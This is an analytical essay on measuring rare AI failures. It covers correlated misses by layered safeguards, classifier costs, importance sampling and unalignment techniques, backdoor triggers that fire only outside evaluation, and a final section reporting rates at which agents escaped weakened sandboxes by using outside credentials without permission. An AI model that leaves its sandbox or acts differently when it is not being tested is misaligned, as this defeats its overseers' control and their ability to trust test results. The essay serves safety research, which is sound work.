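A developer can also make failures rarer without improving the model, by putting safeguards around it. One filter might check users' requests, another might check the model's answers, and a monitor might check an agent's actions. If two such layers each miss 1% of harmful cases and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one harmful case in 10,000. A third such layer would bring that to one in a million. Each layer would add two nines of reliability at about the same cost, so the cost per nine would stay constant.

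### Inputs that are hard for every layer

This multiplication works only if a miss by one layer does not make a miss by the other more likely. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) works out when that is true for systems in which several teams write the same program and a majority vote decides the output. The argument applies equally to safeguards.

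Let θ(x) be the chance that a layer misses input x. If developers build two layers separately but in the same way, both layers miss x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives the mean of θ², which by the definition of variance is

joint miss rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Suppose two safeguards of the same kind are equally likely to miss any given input, and their misses on that input are independent. The chance that both miss a randomly chosen input is the square of their average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across inputs. Multiplying their average miss rates gives only the first term, which is the right answer if every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, the variance is positive, and both safeguards miss the same input more often than this multiplication predicts.

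Two layers can both miss an input far more often than they would if they failed independently. Suppose 1% of inputs defeat each layer half the time, while the rest defeat it one time in 10,000. A single layer then misses about one input in 196. If the layers failed independently, both would miss about one input in 38,000. The true rate is one in 400, because nearly all the joint misses come from the hard 1% of inputs. The last column of the table shows a worse case, in which 0.5% of inputs defeat every layer every time.

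| Layers | Independent misses | Hard inputs missed half the time | Hard inputs always missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 196 | 1 in 196 | 1 in 196 |
| 2 | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 1 in 7.5 million | 1 in 800 | 1 in 200 |
| 4 | 1 in 1.5 billion | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 200 |

Testing one layer cannot distinguish these cases. If the layers miss hard inputs half the time, each further tenfold reduction in the joint miss rate takes more than three extra layers. If they always miss hard inputs, the joint miss rate cannot fall below the share of inputs that are hard. Real inputs probably vary in difficulty more gradually. The layers then catch the easier ones first, and each new layer removes a smaller share of the remaining misses, much as in continued debugging.

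A second layer with different weaknesses can be far more useful than another of the same kind. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions developed by different methods and showed that using different methods lowers the chance of joint failure. With two kinds of layer, the covariance of their miss rates replaces the variance, and it can be zero or negative. Suppose the second layer in the example misses 2% of all inputs, hard or easy. Alone, it misses about four times as many inputs as the first layer, but the pair misses only one in 9,800, compared with one in 400 for two layers of the first kind.

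### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers were already using pairs of such programs in the Airbus A310 and on Swedish railways. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

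The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved students from both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that ordinary testing may catch one-off slips but miss misconceptions that many people share. If so, safeguards could fail in more similar ways as their developers improve them.

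The experiment used one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. But the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several of the shared faults.

Even so, combining the programs helped. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) calculated that having three of the programs vote on each output would cut the average failure rate from 698 to 37 per million inputs, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been about 640-fold. Tripling the programming work therefore added 1.3 nines of reliability instead of 2.8.

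The evidence is less clear on whether redundancy keeps its value as the programs improve. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs from the Knight and Leveson data one by one, the gain from voting first fell to sevenfold and later rose above 90-fold. Another experiment, with 20 programs under six sets of conditions, found gains between twofold and 64-fold. The gain was smallest where the programs were most reliable, and there voting reduced failures only from 38 to 18 per million. Neither experiment was designed to answer this question. If the second experiment's pattern is typical, redundancy helps least at low failure rates, where a further tenfold reduction is hardest to achieve by other means.

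### When the layers share a model

Developers can add redundancy cheaply with AI by running extra copies of a model or asking several models to do the same job. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the initial 200 tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

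Changing the language or the company did not remove the overlap in failures. In each of the three languages, programs failed together on 419 inputs, and the most common mistake was calculating the wrong kind of circle around three points. Three-way voting lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. But one bad program caused more than half of the individual failures, and without it the average before voting would have been about 173. Voting therefore protected well against one bad program but much less against a shared mistake.

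*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two agents both fail when one hands its work to the other. When both agents ran on the same small open model, one failed on 39.4% of tasks and the other on 37.2%. If these failures were independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Of the tasks where at least one agent failed, both failed on 90%.

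Some of these joint failures happen because the first agent's bad work makes the second agent's task harder. Comparing different pairs of models separates out part of that effect. When the two agents used models from different companies, both failed on 79% of the tasks where at least one did. Using two different models clearly helped, but choosing them from different companies brought no significant further benefit. Since these agents failed on more than a third of their tasks, the percentages may not apply to rare misbehavior.

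*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites shared training data as one reason for correlated failures. A developer who uses one copy of a model to monitor another may therefore get much less protection than they would expect from the monitor's error rate alone.

A simple formula shows how shared causes limit the benefit of voting. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) models three agents whose answers go to a majority vote. If each agent fails with probability θ, a fraction γ of those failures has a shared cause, and the voting step itself fails with probability v, the system fails with a probability of approximately

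v + γθ + 3(1 − γ)²θ²

Suppose γ is 10% and v is one in 10,000. The table shows how the value of voting changes as the agents improve.

| One agent fails | The vote of three fails | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 750 | 7.5-fold |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,900 | 5-fold |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,100 | none |

Even with a perfect voting step, redundancy in this example could reduce failures at most tenfold, or by one extra nine of reliability, because the vote cannot correct the tenth of failures that all three agents share. Any further nines have to come from better agents, and the developer has to pay to run three of them.

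### Why nobody can verify independence at very low rates

Assuming independence would also greatly reduce the testing needed for verification. Suppose a developer has shown that each of two filters misses fewer than one harmful request in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing this takes 30,000 harmful test requests per filter without a miss. If the filters were independent, these results would imply a joint miss rate below one in 100 million. Testing the pair directly to that level takes 300 million requests, 10,000 times as many as for each filter.

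Butler and Finelli argued that engineers cannot avoid the larger test by first verifying that programs fail independently. In one of their examples, a single program fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, two such programs fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose the true figure is once in ten million. An engineer who tested the pair for 100 years would have a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. That result would appear to support independence, even though joint failures were a thousand times more common than independence predicts.

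To rule out such cases, the engineer has to measure the joint failure rate, which the independence assumption was meant to make unnecessary. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can refute independence in moderately reliable programs, but they cannot establish it for extremely reliable ones, because the joint failures would be too rare to observe.

The developer can still do a partial check by collecting harmful requests that the first filter missed and running the second filter on them. If the second filter catches all of 300 such requests, it probably misses no more than about 1% of what gets past the first. Combined with the first filter's miss rate of one in 10,000, this supports a joint miss rate of at most about one in a million. Collecting 300 misses by random sampling takes about three million harmful requests. Deliberate search is faster, but the misses it finds may not be typical.

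With three or more layers, knowing how often each pair fails together does not determine how often all of them fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed two cases that matched in the success rate of every component and every pair, yet all three components succeeded together 39% of the time in one case and 33% in the other. They then fitted a standard statistical model to simulated data from the second case. Its lower limit should have held in 95% of simulations, but it held in only 36% with 250 tasks and 1% with 2,000. More data made the estimate more precise but did not correct the model's wrong assumption about how the components fail together.

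They also give a lower limit that assumes nothing about this dependence. In a test of four agents that all succeeded on 53% of tasks, the limit was 41%. Such a cautious limit can prevent false confidence, but it does not make low failure rates easier to demonstrate.

### Pairing a complex safeguard with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) argue in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that these results do not show that diversity is useless. Airbus flight controls with diverse software had accumulated enormous operating experience, apparently without a critical failure where engineers had used diversity. But it is hard to tell how much diversity has improved a particular system.

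They found one arrangement in which multiplication is valid. Channel A is complex and will occasionally fail. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in the way that matters, however long people use it. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state, so the system fails only if both fail. B can fail only if it is imperfect, and whether it is imperfect does not depend on which input arrives. Therefore

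chance of system failure ≤ (chance that A fails on an input) × (chance that B is imperfect)

Hard inputs do not spoil this product, because the bound already allows for the possibility that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system contains about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor. If engineers had estimated a 1% chance of a design fault in the simple system, the bound for the two systems together would have been one failure in 100,000 demands.

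The second factor is a judgment about the design, which engineers support with formal proof, analysis and tests. To gain another nine of reliability from this factor, they must cut their remaining doubt tenfold, and 99.9% confidence that a design is perfect is hard to justify. Their doubts about the two channels may also be linked, and then Littlewood and Rushby need a more cautious calculation. Since either channel can shut the system down, adding a channel can also increase false alarms.

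A fixed limit on an AI agent's payments might be simple enough to count as possibly perfect. But a filter that judges whether an answer is deceptive or dangerous usually relies on a neural network, and engineers cannot credibly show that such a network never fails. For most language model safeguards, they therefore have to measure the joint miss rate.

### The price of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on what it costs to run filters that check requests and answers for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a set of these filters, which the company tested with 10,000 artificial requests designed to defeat the model's own safety training. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports on their 2026 successor.

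| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 4.4%, down from 86% without the filters | one high-risk finding in 198,000 attempts |
| Added computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% |

The 2025 version gained 1.3 nines on its test, and running it took about 18% more computing per nine. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. If the increase was real, it would mean 380,000 extra refusals a day, assuming a hundred million daily conversations. The 2026 rate would mean 50,000 extra refusals a day at the same volume.

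The new design almost certainly reduced the computing needed per nine. Even if the 2026 version only matched the first version's protection, the added computing fell from 18% to about 0.8% per nine. Anthropic says the new version had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach it had tested. But these results do not show how many nines the new version gained, because a search by human testers and a fixed set of artificial requests measure different things, and repeated attempts by the same testers are not independent trials.

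At one stage, Anthropic replaced the separate checks of requests and answers with a single classifier that reads both together. This cut successful attacks by more than half but needed 50% more computing. The company then added a first check that needs very little computing because it uses calculations the model has already made while writing its answer. Only exchanges flagged by this check go on to the classifiers that need more computing. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the complete system uses one-fortieth of the computing of the single classifier.

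Like two graders in sequence, the two stages reduce false alarms, but the second cannot catch what the first misses. Anthropic limits those misses by letting the first check, which takes little compute, flag far more exchanges than it would if every flag led to a refusal. The second stage combines a check of the model's internal calculations with a classifier that reads the text, and Anthropic found that each detects some things the other misses. Littlewood and Miller's model supports combining methods that differ in this way, though the published figures do not include how often both miss the same request. The figures also omit the cost of developing and testing the new design, so the fall in cost per nine is established only for running the filters.

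## Estimating the rate of failures too rare to sample

Measuring a failure rate by random sampling takes about ten times as many outputs each time the rate falls tenfold. Analysts of financial losses and machine breakdowns have long had the same problem. To avoid most of the sampling, they either measure moderately rare events and extrapolate to rarer ones, or simulate a system in which the event is common and correct for the difference. Since 2024, researchers have adapted both approaches to language models.

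### How often a single query fails

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one response to it shows a given behavior. A model's overall failure rate is the average elicitation probability across all the queries it receives, and a few queries can account for most of that average. Suppose one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 50% and all the others have one in a million. The risky queries then cause about 50 failures per million responses, and the others together cause about one.

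Most safety tests sample one or a few outputs per query, which is too few to distinguish a query that never fails from one that fails 1% of the time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 outputs per query in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT to five small open models, without adding wording to defeat the models' safety training. The table shows the share of requests that each model answered harmfully.

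| Model | On one try | At least once in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a request if even one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so it is not a failure rate. But it does show that a refusal on one try is weak evidence of how the model will respond over the next thousand. The number of tries can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B with few tries per request, but more after about 1,000.

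Some of these cases may be grading errors. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would put 63% of requests in the last column even if the model never failed. Olmo's low figure suggests that the grader made such errors much less often, at least on Olmo's answers.

The test took more than three million outputs per model, and it still cannot measure rates much below one in 10,000.

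### Forecasting the riskiest query

Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast the highest elicitation probability among many more queries. They first convert each test query's elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities so that they are easier to compare. Next, they rank the queries by score. The highest of 1,000 scores marks roughly the level that one query in 1,000 exceeds, and the tenth-highest marks the level that one in 100 exceeds. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores,

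ln(1/n) = aψ + b

where 1/n is the share of queries that score above ψ, and a is negative. Extending the line to a larger n gives the forecast score, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns it back into a probability.

If p is written as 10^(−k), the line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies k by the same fraction. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10^(−12) and the highest is 10^(−9). Between these two points k falls by a quarter, from 12 to 9, so on a line through them k falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries.

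| Number of queries | Forecast exponent k | Riskiest query fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 9 | 1 time in a billion |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 1 time in 5.6 million |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | 1 time in 115,000 |
| 1 million | 3.80 | 1 time in 6,300 |

Ordinary testing of the same 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no failures. But the forecast is sensitive to the few riskiest queries. If the riskiest test query had failed once in 100 million tries instead of once in a billion, the forecast for a million queries would be one in 230, about 27 times higher.

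The straight line also depends on the assumption that the tail of the distribution has a Gumbel shape. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, allows two other shapes, and neither gives this line. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with training, where a model's average prediction error also follows a power law. They do not prove that elicitation probabilities must behave this way.

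They tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 queries for each. To save compute, they measured how likely the model was to reply with one fixed harmful sentence. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a single pass gives the exact probability of the sentence, even when that probability is tiny.

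Forecasts of the riskiest query fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When the researchers went from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

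Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* also forecasts misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different sets of background instructions, followed by multiple-choice questions. In one example, the model chooses between creating new policies, which counts as power-seeking, and analyzing existing ones. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Where no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above one half, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. The method therefore had only a small advantage in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

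The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating a million-fold, and nobody has checked a forecast over that range.

The saving can also disappear if one sentence doesn't represent the behavior well. Many different answers can be harmful, so the developer then has to sample outputs and count the harmful ones. Jones and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku with at least 100 outputs per query. With 100 outputs per query, testing 1,000 queries takes 100,000 outputs, as many as trying 100,000 queries once each. Tail forecasts are therefore much more useful when the developer can estimate each query's elicitation probability with little compute.

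### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling is one such way. Let p(x) be the chance that the model produces output x, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if not. The failure rate is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible outputs. Now take a second model, called the proposal, that produces x with probability q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

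failure rate = sum of p(x)h(x) = sum of q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over outputs from the proposal, in which each failure has weight p(x)/q(x). A tester can therefore sample from a model that fails often, weight each failure this way, and estimate the original model's failure rate. The estimate is correct on average, provided the proposal can produce every failure that the original model can.

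Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 outputs, in two ways. The table compares two proposals, both of which fail half the time.

| Output | Original model | Proposal 1 | Weight | Proposal 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Failure A | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.49991 | 0.00002 |
| Failure B | 0.00009 | 0.45 | 0.0002 | 0.00009 | 1 |

With the first proposal, a sample of 500 outputs contains about 250 failures, each with weight 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate, and chance typically moves it by 4.5%. Direct sampling would need five million outputs for the same precision, and 500 direct outputs would most likely contain no failures.

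The second proposal makes failure A common but leaves failure B as rare as before. In about 96% of samples of 500 outputs, B never appears, and the estimate is around 0.00001, a tenth of the true rate. In nearly all the rest, B appears once with a weight of 1, and the estimate is about 20 times the true rate. The estimates still average to the true rate over many samples, but almost every individual estimate is badly wrong. In the usual case, the tester sees 250 failures with equal weights and has no sign of the error.

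Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, express this risk in a formula. If the proposal fails with probability r, the squared relative error of an estimate from N outputs is

(1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

where D measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies different failures. The first term shrinks as failures become more common. D is zero for the first proposal and about 4,500 for the second, which makes the second hardly better than direct sampling.

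D is hard to control for long texts because a text's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 10% in the same direction at each of 100 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of almost 14,000.

### The first tests on language models

In 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested importance sampling and an alternative to it in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs*. It used very small models, with one to four layers, that always output their most likely next token. Each method estimated how often random inputs, such as strings of code or shuffled English words, would make the model output a particular token. The true rates were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model about 65,000 times.

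Here the randomness came from the inputs. ARC's importance sampling favored inputs with tokens that raised the target's score, then reweighted the results to correct for this. The alternative, activation extrapolation, needs no failing input. Its best version recorded the model's internal activations just before the output, split each record into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. A thousand real records yield a million artificial ones, and the tester counts how many would produce the target token.

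Importance sampling was more accurate in ARC's comparison, and both methods beat direct sampling. But before scoring the estimates, ARC adjusted them with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a developer would not know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that importance sampling often finds no failing input for the rarest targets and returns an estimate of zero. Recombining activations avoids this but tends to give estimates that are too high, because the two parts it recombines are not independent. A developer checking for a catastrophic failure may prefer an estimate that is too high to an estimate of zero, but one choosing where to spend a limited budget may not.

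### Steering a model toward unsafe answers

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers. They built the proposal by partly removing a direction associated with refusing from the model's activations, which makes the model refuse less often. They found this direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they mixed the two models' predictions or switched back to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the best settings on a tenth of the requests and used them for the rest.

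The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than direct sampling. For example, 500 outputs were enough to estimate a harmful-answer rate of around one in 10,000. On questions meant to tempt a model into flattery or invented facts, it was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, with the largest advantage on the rarest behavior.

The evidence is weakest at the lowest rates. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with direct counts from 10,000 outputs. A query that fails once in 10,000 times produces about one failure in a sample that size, and from one failure, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, too low to confirm by direct counting.

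The efficiency of their method also makes Jones and colleagues' forecasts more practical, since a tester can measure the probability of eliciting harmful output in general instead of one fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues used their estimates to predict the riskiest query in a new set. This was an easy test, because the new set was only about twice the size of the test set and a random split put differently worded versions of the same requests in both.

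### Reaching one in a billion

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues introduced iterative unalignment, which retrains a copy of the model to produce the rare event often. In each of 300 rounds, the current copy generates 128 texts. A training step then makes the event more likely, while a penalty keeps the copy's predictions close to the original's. The penalty increases when the texts' weights become too uneven. After the last round, the researchers sample new texts from the copy and reweight them.

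At the start, the copy almost never produces the event, so training needs another signal. Yang and colleagues use a helper score that rises as the event becomes more likely. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and delete a database, the score could be the probability of a delete command, even though most such commands would be harmless. A helper score that ignored one route to the failure would cause the same problem as the second proposal in the example.

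Most of their tests checked whether a particular word appears in a short text, because they could calculate the true rate of this precisely. At each step of an ordinary text, the model assigns the word some probability. They added up these probabilities until the word appeared and averaged the sums over many texts, which yields the rate even if the word never appears. This gave reliable reference values for rates as low as one in a billion.

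In 50-token texts by the small model GPT-2, iterative unalignment needed about 1,100 outputs to estimate event rates between one in 100 million and one in ten million to within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Direct sampling needed 92 million outputs for the same accuracy. Iterative unalignment used about 1/950 as much compute as direct sampling, including the compute for training the copy. The reduction was smaller on Gemma-2, a model about 20 times larger.

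In the tests of more complicated events, three given words had to appear in order within ten tokens. The results show when the training is worthwhile.

| True rate | Outputs needed, direct | Outputs needed, iterative unalignment | Total computing saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | none (59 times more needed) |
| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | none (2.4 times more needed) |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4-fold |
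| 1 in 170,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6-fold |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35-fold |

From the second row to the last, the rate falls by almost two nines. Direct sampling needs 83 times as many outputs, but iterative unalignment needs only 4.5 times as many, or slightly more than twice as many per nine. The amount of training stays the same. These are only five events on one small model, but they suggest that estimating each further nine need not take ten times as many outputs as the last. The events were simple, though, and the researchers knew exactly what to look for.

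### Learning which inputs cause failures

When the developer can vary the inputs, importance sampling can also focus on the questions a model gets wrong. Kim and colleagues took nine grade-school math problems and created about 100,000 versions of each by changing names and numbers. Failures were highly concentrated. In a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of the mistakes by OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7.

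The method begins by choosing all names and numbers at random. After each of ten rounds, it raises the probability of the values that appeared in failures, and at the end it reweights the results. It needs only the model's answers and a way to generate questions with known solutions, not access to the model's weights. It also helps developers find and fix faults, since a developer who learns that 2/7 causes failures can add training examples with that fraction.

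The largest saving was 156-fold, for one model on one problem. The others were at most 17-fold, and many were below threefold. Savings were greatest when Kim and colleagues took a majority vote of many answers, because voting removes scattered mistakes and leaves the consistent ones. Users usually get a single answer, and when failures are scattered, the method does little better than random sampling. Most of the failure rates were well above one in 100,000, the rate that corresponds to the "five nines" in the paper's title. The most reliable cases with enough failures to measure had rates near one in 10,000.

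### Blended models and partial answers

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), estimate how often a model gives harmful answers by testing less safe versions of it and extrapolating. They blend the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with those of a copy that no longer refuses. A setting α runs from 0 for the unsafe copy to 1 for the original. They found that once the rate of harmful answers is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. If a request gets a harmful answer 10% of the time at α = 0.5 and 1% of the time at α = 0.7, extrapolating the line gives a rate of about one in 3,200 for the original.

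Their test was to identify, among requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row, those it would answer harmfully at least once in 100,000 tries. The blended models did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer outputs. The test measures how well the method ranks requests by risk, which is easier than estimating each rate accurately. The method also beat importance sampling, but only a version that used the fully unsafe copy as the proposal, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues made to keep the weights stable.

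Another approach needs no second model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers with the original model and pause them at intervals. They copy partial answers that seem to be heading toward a failure and drop some of the others, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same.

This helps because a rare failure may consist of several less rare steps. If an answer must pass four stages, each with a 10% chance, only one in 10,000 answers passes them all. If each stage starts with 1,000 partial answers, about 100 pass, and copying those restores the number to 1,000. Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate is right on average however they group the partial answers, though poor grouping makes it less precise. They can also reuse the outputs if the definition of a failure changes.

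### What each method needs and saves

| Method | Access needed | Lowest rate checked | Saving | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Probabilities of given sentences, or many outputs per query | 1 query in about 100,000 | Up to about 1,000 times fewer queries | Shape of the tail, few top queries |
| Input reweighting (ARC) | Model weights and a precisely defined set of inputs | 1 in a billion, in tiny models | No single figure | Finding no failing input |
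| Steered model (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer outputs | Kinds of failure the steered model misses |
| Failure-prone inputs (Kim and colleagues) | Answers only | About 1 in 10,000 | Mostly 1 to 17 times fewer outputs | Scattered failures |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights and retraining | 1 in a billion, against calculated rates | Over 800-fold in computing below 1 in 10 million | Routes to failure that training misses |
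| Blended models (Pernice and Aranguri) | Next-token scores and a less safe copy | 1 in 100,000 | Up to 30 times fewer outputs when ranking requests | The trend may not stay straight |

With a 10- to 20-fold saving, the same budget can measure failure rates 10 to 20 times lower, a gain of 1 to 1.3 nines. A developer who could afford to measure a rate of one in 100,000 by direct sampling could instead measure one in a million or slightly lower. If the saving stays at that level, the next nine still costs ten times as much. Cost grows more slowly only if the saving increases as failures become rarer, as it did for iterative unalignment.

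Most of these methods require the model's weights or its next-token scores. An independent tester who can only query a company's model is therefore largely limited to searching for failure-prone inputs.

### Where the estimates can mislead

A precise estimate for one query may not apply to another with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering harmfully, but for the riskiest paraphrase the chance was 19%. The operational profile therefore matters more than the precision of any single estimate.

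With reweighting, the tester needs far fewer outputs, but the grader has to be just as accurate, because reweighting doesn't correct the grader's errors and can increase the effect of each one on the estimate. In the example with two proposals, a harmless output has a weight of 2 and a real failure under the first proposal has a weight of 0.0002. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless output, that mistake adds as much to the estimate as 10,000 real failures. In a sample of 500 outputs, it raises the estimated rate from 0.01% to about 0.4%.

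Importance sampling can estimate the rate of known kinds of failure with fewer samples, but it doesn't reduce the number needed to bound the rate of unknown kinds that the proposal misses. A tester can limit the risk of missing failures by drawing some outputs from the original distribution, as Kim and colleagues do with 10% to 50% of theirs. But if only 10% of a million outputs come from the original distribution, the rule of three applies to only those 100,000. They can rule out a missed kind of failure only down to a rate of about three in 100,000, the same bound that 100,000 outputs would give without importance sampling.

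The hardest failures to estimate are those that depend on a trigger absent from the tests. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its input contains a certain password of eight random letters. In a test of 1,000 ordinary queries, the elicitation probabilities can follow a perfectly straight line and lead to a forecast that the riskiest of a million queries would elicit the misbehavior one time in 6,300. But a query with the password would elicit it every time, and the tail of the ordinary queries contains no information about that password. The same problem arises if the trigger is any sign that the model is in real use rather than under evaluation.

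ARC's proposed remedy is to test on a distribution of inputs so broad that every possible trigger has some chance of appearing, though that chance may be extremely small. A random guess at the eight-letter password succeeds about once in 209 billion tries, so a method that has to find a failing input would probably give an estimate of zero. Activation extrapolation might still work, because it needs no such input. ARC compares the problem to a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. Anyone can estimate how often the function gives a chosen result by treating it as random, even though finding an input that gives that result is infeasible. But a deliberately hidden trigger may not behave randomly, and in ARC's own tests activation extrapolation was less accurate than the approach that has to find failing inputs, even on models with at most four layers.

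## Release tests and deployment records of language models

When a company releases a language model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on how the model behaved in tests. Companies repeat some tests on each new model, so system cards are the closest equivalent to Waymo's running reliability record. In these tests, several kinds of misbehavior have become about ten times rarer within a few releases. Records from real use are much less extensive, and test results have become less reliable predictors of behavior in real use because models now often identify their situation as a likely test.

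### A tenfold drop in a weakened sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and puts something useful outside it. The test has 26 kinds of weak sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The instructions may urge the agent to hurry or search widely, but they never authorize it to leave the sandbox. A stronger sandbox around the weak one protects real systems.

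In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The figure was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also publishes a narrower count, called misaligned use, of cases where the model had no reasonable grounds to think it had permission.

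| Model | Release in 2026 | Used outside credentials or files | Misaligned use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | no figure | 12.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | 3.3% | between 0.6% and 1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | 3.1% | between 0.6% and 1.6% |

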